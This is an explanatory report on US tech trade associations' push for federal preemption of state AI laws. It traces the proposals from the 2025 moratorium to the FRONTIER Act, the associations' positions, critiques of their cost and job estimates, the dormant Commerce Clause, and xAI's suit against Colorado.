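# US tech trade associations' arguments for overriding state AI laws

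## What have the trade associations asked Washington to do about state AI laws?

The United States has no general federal AI law, and state legislatures have filled much of the gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry count of 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which 131 were enacted. Some of the resulting laws govern how employers or lenders may use AI in decisions about people. Others impose safety duties on the companies that train the most powerful models.

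Since 2025, five national trade associations have asked Congress and the White House to replace state AI laws with a single national standard: the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, NetChoice, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) and the Business Software Alliance (BSA). They usually call the current situation a "patchwork", meaning that state laws differ in definitions, duties and enforcement. They largely agree on this complaint but have agreed less on the remedy, and Congress had not enacted any version of a national standard by early December 2026.

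### The terms of the dispute

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law, and it is express when Congress specifies in a statute which state laws are displaced. A June 2026 House draft would have displaced a California law that requires AI developers to post summaries of their training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A moratorium only suspends state power for a time, and Congress does not have to put a federal rule in its place. Under the ten-year moratorium that the House proposed in 2025, a state could have kept a law on AI in hiring but could not have enforced it until the moratorium ended.

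Grandfathering lets laws already enacted stay in force while blocking new ones. For example, Congress might let one state keep an AI safety law from 2025 but forbid its neighbour to pass the same law in 2027. A federal floor sets a minimum that states can exceed, while a federal ceiling bars stricter state rules. If Congress gave AI companies fifteen days to report a serious accident, a state could still require a report within three days under a floor but not under a ceiling.

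A developer builds an AI model or system, and a deployer uses it in a product or in a decision about people. If a supermarket chain uses software that ranks job applicants to choose whom to interview, the firm that trained the software is the developer and the chain is the deployer. In a letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, BSA (2026) added the integrator, a company that modifies AI at the system level before someone else deploys it. These roles matter because Congress can override state rules for developers while leaving every rule for deployers in place, as both House proposals of 2026 do.

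### Whom the five represent

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has the broadest membership. The Meat Institute, the Independent Petroleum Association of America and well over a hundred state and local chambers signed its June 2025 letter to Senate leaders (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025). Most businesses in these groups buy AI rather than build it, so the state rules likely to affect them are those on its use. A federal law that covered only developers would leave those rules in place.

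NetChoice and CCIA represent large internet companies. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) lists Google, Amazon, TikTok and X among NetChoice's members. Such companies develop AI models and run the services where people use them, so they have reason to care about audits, trade secrets and liability as well as uniform rules. CCIA also lobbies at the state level. It opposed a broad Connecticut AI bill at a committee hearing in March 2026 and in May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it.

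The Consumer Technology Association (2025) told the Speaker of the House in a letter that small businesses make up 80% of its members. The leaders of its Entrepreneur Council, who signed the letter, argued that only the largest companies can afford the lawyers to follow fifty sets of rules. CTA can use this argument to answer the charge that preemption is a gift to "Big Tech". However, the 80% figure only counts members and doesn't show how much influence the large ones have within the association.

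BSA's members, including Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP, Workday and OpenAI, sell software to other organisations. These customers are deployers, often in hiring, finance or other fields where a state may regulate the decision itself. That is probably why BSA focuses on dividing duties between the maker and the user of a system, and why it talks about trust and adoption at least as much as invention. Vendors whose customers hesitate to buy need rules that those customers trust, and banning state laws without replacing them would not provide any.

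### The federal proposals, from May 2025 to December 2026

The House Energy and Commerce Committee made the first proposal in May 2025, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. House Republicans put it in the budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority if its contents bear on the budget. A plain ban on state laws does not easily meet that test, so the Senate version made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband funding. One supporter, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, called this "threading the budgetary needle". On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, after a backlash from consumer groups and from state attorneys general and members of Congress of both parties.

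That autumn President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026), and House Republicans tried to attach a moratorium to the annual defence bill but failed again. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter from opponents of preemption, attributes the defeat to a revolt by state legislators, attorneys general and the public.

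Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. He also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of their federal broadband money, a form of pressure that the Senate had dropped in July. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a nonbinding four-page legislative framework, in which it asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", with exceptions for fraud, child protection and some other matters.

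On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years in exchange for federal duties on the largest developers, including published safety frameworks and outside audits. The Democratic co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy declined to support the draft the day it was released, and Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

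After seven weeks of revisions, the sponsors introduced the part on advanced models on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states could impose no "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three fields: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. State rules for deployers and users would stand. The override now covered fewer subjects, but the sponsors had dropped its three-year limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposes the preemption, objected to that change. The House referred the bill to committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by September.

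On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version, in which the clause on state law becomes "floor preemption", meaning that state laws that protect people more than the federal act would survive. In her release, carried by Targeted News Service, she promised the full text later, but it had not appeared by 29 November. The present Congress's unfinished bills lapse in early January 2027, when a Democratic majority takes over the House, so supporters of any version will probably have to introduce it in the next Congress.

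### What each association said

The table lists the main proposals and the associations' public responses to each. "None found" means that no public statement on that proposal was found. The association may still have had a position or lobbied in private.

| Proposal | Chamber | NetChoice | CCIA | CTA | BSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May to July 2025 | Supported | Supported | None found | Supported | Described its aim without endorsing it |
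| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Welcomed; asked Congress for a permanent policy | None found | None found | None found | Welcomed its call for legislation |
| White House framework, March 2026 | None found | Welcomed | Noted its urgency; warned against over-restriction | None found | Welcomed; urged a precise override |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | None found | Welcomed; sought changes on audits and data sharing | None found | None found | Welcomed; offered input on definitions, thresholds and audits |
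| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |

CTA "enthusiastically" backed the moratorium, the Chamber's coalition backed it "strongly", and NetChoice urged the Senate to keep what it called a temporary pause. All three presented the pause as a step toward federal rules, but it would not have required Congress to pass any. The Chamber acknowledged this in its letter, writing that Congress would have time to consider tailored regulations and adopt them "as necessary". Under that wording, ten years with no state enforcement and no new federal statute would have been an acceptable result.

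BSA did not join them in endorsing the moratorium. On 26 June 2025, five days before the Senate vote, BSA (2025) issued a statement by Craig Albright, its head of US government relations. Albright wrote that the pause "seeks to address a worst-case scenario" in which state laws would contradict one another, prove impractical and weigh on companies that make or use AI. This fairly sympathetic description could be mistaken for an endorsement, but the only thing the statement says BSA "supports" is "clear and consistent national standards", in its last sentence.

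CCIA almost certainly favors preemption, although its cells in the table are blank. It has opposed state bills in the name of uniformity, and in November 2025 its chief economist published an estimate of what the federal government would gain from preemption. The cells are blank because CCIA has no recorded position on those particular texts. Its response to the White House framework was guarded. Its president, Matt Schruers, said that the framework "underscores the urgency" of American leadership in AI, and added that an overly restrictive approach might invite legal challenge.

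After the executive order, the associations kept asking for a statute. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) commended Trump and called it "essential" that Congress make a national policy permanent. BSA (2025) mainly welcomed the order's instruction that the White House prepare a legislative proposal. In January, CTA and NetChoice signed Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) alongside conservative and free-market groups. NetChoice has been the most direct about the limits of executive action. When the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement on AI, NetChoice (2026) replied that non-binding guidance "cannot substitute for true legal preemption" and urged the commission to advise Congress on a national framework.

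NetChoice and BSA both welcomed the White House's own framework when it was published, but they differed on how far an override should go. NetChoice's policy director, Patrick Hedger, contrasted a light-touch approach with "50 different confusing and conflicting regulatory regimes". In BSA's *National AI Legislative Framework Sets Path for Action by Congress* (2026), its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, asked for "Preemption with Precision", an override that leaves the states some room. BSA said it wanted this partly because it thought this was the best path to a law that both parties would accept and keep.

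The June draft paired preemption with new federal requirements, and the two associations that responded both focused on those requirements. NetChoice called the draft "a great start" and praised its federal standard, but objected to an "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing duties that might expose trade secrets. BSA (2026) called it "credible and substantive" and said that it would comment on model definitions, regulatory thresholds, and auditing and reporting. Its statement did not mention preemption, which is odd for a group that has long asked for a national approach. Perhaps it did not want to be associated with the most disputed clause of a bill it otherwise liked.

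None of the five associations is known to have responded to the FRONTIER Act. A few days after the bill's introduction, Rep. Lori Trahan's office published praise from nine organisations in *What They're Saying*. Most were AI policy and safety groups, and none were among the five associations. The bill's terms suggest some reasons. It kept the outside audits that NetChoice had objected to and narrowed the override that had made the June draft attractive. In a letter to the Senate thirteen days before the bill appeared, BSA asked for a national standard on both the development and the use of AI, but the FRONTIER Act leaves use to the states. BSA also wanted any safety rules for advanced models to depend on a test of capabilities as well as on computing power, whereas the bill defines such models by computing power alone. The Chamber's meatpackers and CTA's start-ups mostly don't train models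 using anywhere near 10²⁶ operations, so they stood to gain little from the bill.

Trahan's November revision moves further from what the associations have asked for. It would make federal law a floor, so a developer would owe the federal duties everywhere, plus any stricter duties a state kept or added. In 2025 CTA complained about "50 different regulatory regimes", which a floor would still allow. A floor also conflicts with BSA's milder request that federal law displace "corresponding" state obligations, because a stricter state rule on the same subject would survive. It could still bring some uniformity in practice if most states accepted the federal minimum and stopped legislating, but it would not require them to.

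## How much do differing state AI laws cost, and do the associations' figures show it?

The associations' shared complaint is mainly about cost. Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, argued it at length in the association's 2025 paper *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws*. Where state laws differ, a company that sells an AI tool in every state has to write separate contract terms, perhaps build separate versions of the product, and pay lawyers to read each law. It also takes on more legal risk, since a single state that lets individuals sue can make insurers unwilling to cover a whole category of tools. Wagener expects vendors to release products later and invest less, so employers and workers would take up AI more slowly.

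Most of these costs are fixed, meaning they hardly depend on a company's sales. A $50,000 legal review equals 5% of revenue for a start-up with sales of $1 million, but 0.005% for a company with sales of $1 billion. If the argument is right, differing laws hurt small firms most.

The reasoning is plausible, but the cost of differing state laws is hard to measure because companies' compliance spending covers two things. Some of it pays for the duties themselves, such as testing a hiring tool for bias, and would continue under a national law with the same duties. Only the rest, which goes to handling differences between states, is a cost of the patchwork. A weak national standard could reduce both, but much of the saving would then come from weaker rules rather than uniform ones.

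### CCIA's estimate of $600 billion

Wagener published the estimate on 28 November 2025, during the failed attempt to pass preemption through the defence bill. According to the estimate, preemption would save the federal government $39 billion on procurement and raise an extra $561 billion in tax revenue between 2026 and 2035.

The procurement part starts with the $126 billion or so that the federal government spends each year on professional services such as consulting and accounting, or about $1.3 trillion over ten years. CCIA's own research put the average productivity gain for workers who use AI tools at 15%. Wagener assumed that preemption would raise AI adoption among contractors by 20%, multiplied the two figures to get a 3% productivity gain, and took 3% of $1.3 trillion. CCIA gives no source for the 20%. The calculation works only if the 20% means 20 percentage points, so that one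 worker in five starts using AI because of preemption. If half of the contractors' workers already use AI, a 20% increase adds only ten points, and the saving halves to about $20 billion. For the government to save the full amount, contractors would also have to pass on the entire gain in lower prices.

The tax part is fourteen times as large and has a more serious flaw. It relies on *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), a study from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The study estimated that AI would raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035. Wagener applied this to the Congressional Budget Office's forecast to get about $660 billion of extra GDP in 2035, added smaller amounts for the earlier years, and took 17.3% of the total, the average share of GDP that the federal government collects. But Arnon measured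 the 1.5% against an economy without AI, while Wagener's table uses it as the difference between GDP with preemption and GDP without it. Wagener credited preemption with all the growth that Arnon projected from AI, which assumes that AI would add nothing if state laws stayed in force.

This doesn't fit with the procurement step, in which preemption raises adoption by only 20%. If preemption accounted for a fifth of the AI gain, for illustration, the extra revenue would be about $112 billion, and the total with procurement would be about $151 billion. Nobody knows the right fraction, and it could be much smaller. Arnon also gave a "very preliminary" estimate that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years, which is less than the revenue CCIA expects from overriding state AI laws.

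Wagener justified counting so much by arguing that, without preemption, fragmentation would push most of the benefits of AI beyond the ten-year window. Even if so, that would not justify counting all of them, and Wagener cited no evidence of such a delay. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey *Empowering Small Business* (2025), the share of small firms that said they use generative AI rose from 23% in 2023 to 58% in 2025, while state legislatures were passing AI laws. This gives no sign of a slowdown so far, but it is weak evidence about the future because some of the broadest laws had not yet taken effect.

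CCIA had estimated a smaller gain six months earlier, of up to $269 billion over a decade, in Wagener's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (27 May 2025).

| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Extra adoption due to preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Procurement saving | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra GDP credited to preemption over ten years | $1.2 trillion | About $3.2 trillion |
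| Extra tax revenue | Up to $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | Up to $269 billion | About $600 billion |

The total more than doubled even though Wagener lowered the productivity gain, mainly because the method changed. In May Wagener counted the same $120 billion of extra GDP every year, but in November let the gain build up to $659 billion a year by 2035. Both times, Wagener credited preemption with the full benefit of AI. Neither calculation includes the number of state laws, their strictness or the differences between them, so the totals would be the same however many laws the states had passed.

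### The Chamber's estimates of lost jobs

The U.S. Chamber focused on jobs. In an article of 18 November 2025, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) cited a projection that the Colorado AI Act would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output by 2030. The projection came from *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025), published by the Common Sense Institute, a research group that promotes free enterprise. *Unintended Costs* used REMI, a commercial model of regional economies, to estimate the law's possible effects.

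The model requires an estimate of how much the law would raise costs as an input, and Young and colleagues had little data on that. They assumed that production costs would rise 1% in six sectors: finance, housing, healthcare, education, insurance and legal services. They called this conservative and said they wanted to show how much damage even a small cost increase could do. The 40,000 jobs figure is therefore the estimated effect of a 1% rise in costs from any cause. The model cannot show whether Colorado's law would have caused such a rise, which is the point in dispute.

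Young and colleagues' other results depend heavily on the starting assumption. For the use of AI in hiring and other personnel decisions, they tried to estimate the direct cost of compliance by assuming that employers would spend 5% to 10% more on personnel technology, or $49.7 million to $99.4 million across the state. With the higher amount, they estimated 1,480 fewer jobs in 2030. For AI developers, they estimated a loss of 328 jobs when they assumed a 17% cut in the growth of venture capital, and a loss of 30,359 when they assumed that the technology sector's whole contribution to growth would shrink by about 40%.

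The Chamber then produced national estimates. Crenshaw and Richards reported that applying Colorado's requirements nationwide could slow small businesses' AI investment by 0.17% and cost 92,000 jobs, but they did not explain where the 0.17% came from. They added that a 1% decline in productivity, which they said the Common Sense Institute "projects" for Colorado, could cost up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP nationally by 2030. The institute made no such projection. Young and colleagues took the 1% from a James Madison Institute paper on Florida, which they described as "based solely on an empirical assumption", and asked what would happen if Colorado had the same decline. The national estimate of up to 713,000 lost jobs therefore rests on an assumption about Florida, not on any measurement of a law's effect on productivity.

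The Chamber's model estimates the cost of strict rules, so even with better inputs it could not show the cost of a patchwork. If every state adopted Colorado's law word for word, companies would face uniform rules, and the model would still show the losses. A federal law with the same content would presumably cost as much. Young and colleagues also left out most effects on consumers, including any benefit to people whom the law would have protected from discrimination. Colorado has since repealed the law on which the 40,000-job estimate is based, before it took effect.

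### The small-business survey and the California figure

The Chamber's other main evidence is the survey of small businesses. Teneo Research, a polling firm, questioned 3,870 firms with fewer than 250 employees online between 6 and 26 June 2025. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 65% strongly or somewhat agreed that they worried about higher compliance and litigation costs from "different state laws on privacy, AI, and technology" in states where they are not headquartered. That was 14 percentage points more than in 2024. TechInformed's *Fragmented AI and privacy rules may slow small business AI adoption* reports that the Chamber was still citing the survey in testimony for a congressional hearing on 30 June 2026.

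This is decent evidence that many owners are worried, though those who expect higher costs have not necessarily paid any. It is more relevant to the cost of differing state laws than the job models are, because respondents were asked about differences between states. However, they were asked whether they agreed with a statement that described the worry, which tends to raise the number who agree. The statement also covered privacy and technology laws in general, whereas Crenshaw and Richards reported the result as concern about "conflicting AI laws and regulations".

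A later question was what firms would do if government required disclosure of AI use, risk assessments and human oversight. A third said AI would become more expensive for them, 29% said they would use fewer AI platforms, 28% said they would use AI for fewer tasks, and 21% said they would be less likely to use it. The Chamber's article described these results as a third of firms scaling back and "another fifth" being less likely to use AI at all. Respondents could choose several answers, so these groups probably overlap. The question also didn't mention differences between states, and the same firms might well give the same answers about a federal law.

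Crenshaw and Richards gave one figure for the yearly cost to a single firm, nearly $16,000 for a small business in California. They attributed it to the California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decisions combined with new privacy and cybersecurity requirements. The agency adopted these as one package, and its *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* lists privacy updates, cybersecurity, risk assessments, automated decisions and insurance together. The share of the $16,000 that comes from regulating AI is unknown.

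The Chamber also warns in its article that small businesses elsewhere would have to absorb significant costs to operate in California too, and that a local coffee shop owner would hesitate to use AI to expand across state lines. Few coffee shops would need the cybersecurity audits in that package. According to Morrison Foerster's *CCPA Regulations on Cybersecurity Risk Assessments* (2025), a business needs one if it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data. It also needs one if it has revenue above $25 million and handles either data on 250,000 consumers or households or sensitive data on 50,000 consumers.

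### Estimates from outside the associations

California's regulator first estimated that the package would cost businesses $9.725 billion over ten years, then narrowed the rules and cut the estimate to $4.835 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). That is still nearly half a billion dollars a year in one state, so the associations are right that compliance can be expensive. But this figure too is a forecast, and it combines the cost of AI rules with that of privacy and cybersecurity rules. The regulator halved its estimate by requiring less of businesses, without making California's rules more like those of other states.

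Young and colleagues cite research by Jia, Jin and Wagman on the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. After it took effect, venture investment in European technology firms fell relative to the United States, with at least 17% less deal activity and nearly 40% less money raised in the average deal. Another study they cite found that the number of new mobile apps entering the market halved. These large effects on young companies support the claim that compliance burdens small firms. But the regulation is a single law for the whole union, adopted partly to replace differing national rules. The research is therefore evidence about the burden of demanding rules, and it suggests that start-ups can suffer under a uniform standard too.

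To find the cost of the differences alone, a researcher would have to compare what companies spend complying with several states' AI laws with what they would spend complying with one equally strict law. No published comparison of this kind is known, either from the five associations or from an independent source.

### How many state laws bind private companies?

The associations have no direct measure of cost, so they often cite the number of bills. CCIA counted 1,134 bills and 131 laws for 2025, using National Conference of State Legislatures data updated that July. It suggested that each state could keep passing two or three AI laws a year, each conflicting with another state's, until AI adoption slowed "to a crawl".

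The conference's database covers almost anything to do with AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025) breaks down 1,033 of the bills in it and puts only 10.5% under private-sector use. Another 12.5% concern government use, 6% studies and 4.5% elections. The 10.5% probably understates the share that affects business, since some bills in other categories, such as health, also bind private companies.

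The forum, a nonprofit that works on privacy, made a narrower count in *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025). It left out bills that merely mention AI, change criminal law or concern matters such as elections and public education, and found 210 that could affect private companies' development or use of AI. Of those with a direct effect, governors had signed eleven by October 2025 and nine were awaiting a decision.

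MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for corporate clients, started with a wider set of bills and reached a similar result. Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* lists 1,208 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025 and 144 enacted, of which 28 put specific duties on private developers or deployers. Sixty-seven of the new laws dealt with deepfakes, mostly by punishing the people who make or share them.

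Most of the 28 are narrow as well. In MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), an earlier list of 26, only five count as broad. The others include a Nevada law that stops utilities from letting AI make the final decision to cut off service in an emergency and a California law that makes food-delivery platforms offer customers a human to talk to, neither of which affects most software companies.

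A low count of state laws can also mislead, because it leaves out agency rules such as California's, and one broad law in a large state may cost more than twenty narrow ones. The most important figure is how many states regulate the same product differently. Neither CCIA's November article nor CTA's 2025 letter to Senate leaders names two laws that a company could not obey at once, though the letter called state bills "outright contradictory". Laws that don't contradict each other can still be costly, for instance if each requires a differently worded notice.

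That milder problem grew in 2026. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that represents start-ups, counts more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states. It also reports that states increasingly favored narrow laws on particular products and uses over broad ones, and that the main problem for start-ups is inconsistency rather than any single rule. The clearest example is companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support. California and New York passed laws on them in 2025, and at least fourteen states enacted laws on them or similar products in 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

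CCIA published a review of the year's legislation on 1 December 2026. In the press release, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, Jones (2026) said that nearly every state with an active session had considered AI bills, and that California had enacted several on chatbots and digital replicas. Jones acknowledged that the bills address "legitimate concerns" but warned that differing definitions, duties and enforcement "can increase compliance costs", without giving a dollar figure. This claim is much more modest than the $600 billion claim of a year earlier, and the evidence supports it better.

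### Small firms and laws for the largest developers

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) has relied most on the small-firm argument. In a letter to Senate leaders dated 24 June 2025, it wrote that start-ups and small businesses "stand to lose the most" from a patchwork of state laws, because compliance could cost them more than building the product (CTA, 2025). It added that state rules protect entrenched companies instead of restraining them. This follows from the fixed-cost reasoning, and the European evidence gives it some support.

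But several of the most prominent state laws do not apply to small firms. California's SB 53, which requires published safety frameworks, covers only large developers of the most advanced models. The audit law that Illinois passed in 2026 also covers certain large developers. *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws* (2026) describes a state law that is due to apply from January 2027 and binds only model makers with revenue above $500 million. A start-up pays nothing directly to comply with such laws, although its suppliers might pass on some of their costs. Few small firms build AI themselves. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey, 63% of those that use AI rely mostly or entirely on tools from other companies, and 8% rely mostly or entirely on their own.

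Small firms are more exposed to laws on how businesses use AI. Maine requires a clear notice if a chatbot might lead customers to think they are dealing with a person, and Illinois limits what therapists may do with AI. But a therapist who practises only in Illinois doesn't face a patchwork of state laws. Small firms have the best case against differing state laws when they sell a regulated product, such as a companion chatbot, in many states. The FRONTIER Act would probably do little for those firms, because it would leave most of the chatbot laws in place.

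## Does AI's trade across state lines justify overriding the states?

Besides cost, the associations appeal to interstate commerce. On the day Trump signed Executive Order 14365, NetChoice applauded it and called the federal government "the appropriate regulator to govern interstate commerce like AI tools". Associations that make this appeal could be making any of three arguments. The first is a policy argument that Congress should write the rules because companies sell AI nationally. The second is a complaint about spillover, that a national company follows the strictest state's law everywhere, so one state governs people who did not elect its legislature. The third is a constitutional argument that some state AI laws are already invalid because they burden trade between states. Each argument needs its own test, since a state law can be constitutional and still be bad policy.

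### A national market

The policy claim has a sound factual basis, because a model trained in California answers questions from users in every state. This interstate trade allows Congress to override state AI laws, but doesn't establish that it should. Congress has left most insurance regulation to the states since 1945, even though Americans also buy insurance from national companies. For new drugs, it instead chose to have a single federal agency approve them for the whole country.

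The claim is stronger for building AI than for using it. A developer trains a model once for the whole country, so two states' rules on training would apply to the same act. A Denver landlord who screens tenants with AI software makes a local decision about a local apartment, even if the software came from elsewhere. The claim also supports having a federal rule, so it does little to justify the 2025 moratorium, which came with none.

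### The strictest state

In the 1990s the political scientist David Vogel called this kind of spillover the "California effect", after the state's strict rules on car emissions. It tends to occur when a state's market is too large for companies to abandon and making a separate product for that state would cost more than applying its rule everywhere.

Some duties in state AI laws have effects in other states. Once a developer publishes a safety framework to comply with California's SB 53, people in every state can read it. But deployers can meet most of their duties within a single state. For example, an employer can send Colorado's required notice only to applicants in Colorado.

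Where spillover does occur, it undercuts the complaint about fifty sets of rules. A company that applies the strictest state's rule everywhere may dislike that rule, or resent that California wrote it, but it has only one rule to follow. The two complaints can be partly reconciled if states are strict about different things. If one state requires outside audits and another requires accident reports within three days, a national company has to do both, and no single legislature chose that combination. The company can still meet both duties with one compliance programme.

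State laws can also burden a company when their duties contradict each other, or when it can comply only by treating each state differently. NetChoice warned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that state officials with opposing politics might enforce subjective rules, so that "compliance in one jurisdiction could easily trigger liability in another". Its comments, like CCIA's article and CTA's letter, named no pair of state duties that conflict in this way. NetChoice instead asked the FTC to identify conflicting state mandates in a report to Congress, which suggests that it had no list of its own.

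Two states' laws could conflict if one held a company liable when its hiring tool rejected women more often than men, and the other forbade any adjustment of scores by sex. The company could often comply by using different settings in each state, at some expense. It would be unable to comply with both laws only if they applied to something it does once, such as training the model.

If a company withdraws a product nationwide because of a California law, people in Ohio have a real grievance, since they had no vote on it. A federal ceiling would remove that grievance but create another, because Californians would lose a law their own legislature passed. Congress at least answers to voters in both states. A federal floor would not help Ohio, since the strictest state could still set national practice. The July version of the FRONTIER Act applied its ceiling to developers' transparency, audits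 and incident reports, which is roughly where one state's law is most likely to affect other states. Trahan's November revision would remove that ceiling.

### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. The Supreme Court has long inferred that this power also limits the states, even where Congress has not acted. This limit is known as the dormant Commerce Clause.

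The doctrine is strictest on laws that discriminate against other states. In *Granholm v. Heald* (2005), the Court struck down Michigan and New York rules that made it easier for local wineries than for out-of-state ones to ship directly to customers. A state that required audits only of AI developers based elsewhere would discriminate in the same way. But a law does not discriminate merely because most of the companies it burdens are in other states. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Court let Maryland bar oil refiners from running petrol stations, although no refiner was based in Maryland. This precedent matters for state AI laws because few states have a major AI developer.

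Laws that treat local and outside companies alike face an easier test, set in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). The Court ruled that such a law stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits. Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state instead of at its plant just across the border in California, which would have required a new packing plant costing about $200,000. Arizona lost because it mainly wanted the boxes to identify the cantaloupes as coming from Arizona, and the Court thought this benefit too slight to justify the expense.

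*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) is the case closest to the spillover complaint. California had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in very small pens, or from their offspring. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states. The producers argued that farmers elsewhere would have to change how they raised pigs in general, because the meat from one pig is sold in many states. All nine justices refused to treat such effects outside the state as an almost automatic reason to strike down a law.

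The producers also lost under *Pike*, by five votes to four, but the five justices in the majority disagreed about why. Some thought the producers had not plausibly alleged a substantial burden, and others thought judges could not weigh economic costs against moral concern for animals. Six justices kept the *Pike* test. Five justices, including the four dissenters, accepted that the producers had plausibly alleged such a burden, so an AI company with good evidence of its costs might do better. *Ross* also left room to challenge a state law that directly regulates transactions between outsiders with no connection to the state.

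Suppose a state requires lenders to tell its residents when AI helped reject their loan applications, and to offer them a human review. The law treats local and outside lenders alike, so it doesn't discriminate. Lenders can limit the notices and reviews to applicants in that state, and the benefits go to people the legislature represents. A court would very probably uphold it. The state would have a weaker case if it applied the law to a resident who was living in Texas for the summer and borrowed from a Texas bank there. A court could refuse to apply the law to that loan and leave it otherwise in force.

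### Congress does not need to win in court

Congress can override state AI laws whether or not they violate the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits what states may do when Congress has not legislated. When Congress does legislate, it uses its own power over interstate commerce, and valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law even when the state law is otherwise constitutional. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that this power covers marijuana that people grow at home for their own medical use, because such activity, taken together, can affect a national market, so the power covers commercial AI much more clearly.

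Under *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), Congress must override state law by regulating private companies or giving them a federal right. It cannot order state legislatures not to pass a law. A federal standard for AI developers could easily meet this requirement, but a moratorium on state laws with no federal standard might have led to a legal challenge.

Lawsuits are a poor substitute for a federal statute. As Jung pointed out in an article for the Washington Legal Foundation, each suit can challenge only one law, and the plaintiff has to prove that law unconstitutional.

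### xAI's suit against Colorado

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and a member of NetChoice, tested the constitutional claim on 9 April 2026. It sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court to block the Colorado AI Act before it took effect. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company brought six claims under four parts of the Constitution.

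Only part of the suit concerned interstate commerce. xAI argued that the act regulated companies outside Colorado and burdened trade between states, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* summarises the complaint as saying that the act applied whenever an AI system affected a Colorado resident, wherever the interaction took place. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado’s AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* reports that xAI also noted it is a Nevada company with headquarters in California and no offices in Colorado.

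This argument is hard to win after *Ross*. An AI decision about a Colorado resident has some connection with Colorado, even if the developer has no office there. The claim of excessive burden is less settled, but xAI would need evidence of what the act cost companies, and the associations' own estimates would provide little.

xAI's other claims had nothing to do with interstate trade. It argued that the act violated the First Amendment by forcing it to change what its chatbot, Grok, tells users. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, xAI wrote that it would have to redesign, retrain or constrain the model. It also called key terms unconstitutionally vague. Finally, it objected under the Equal Protection Clause that the act exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. If these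 claims succeeded, they would limit a similar federal law too, so they don't support moving the same rules from the states to Congress.

The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under Trump's order, according to the National Law Review. In its announcement, the department alleged a violation of equal protection. It objected to the exemption for diversity and to the duty to prevent unintentional disparate impact, meaning worse results for one race or sex. NetChoice later described the department's claims as resting on the First and Fourteenth Amendments, but the announcement mentions only the Fourteenth. Neither account lists a claim about interstate commerce, even though the department had set up its AI task force partly to challenge state laws that unconstitutionally regulate it.

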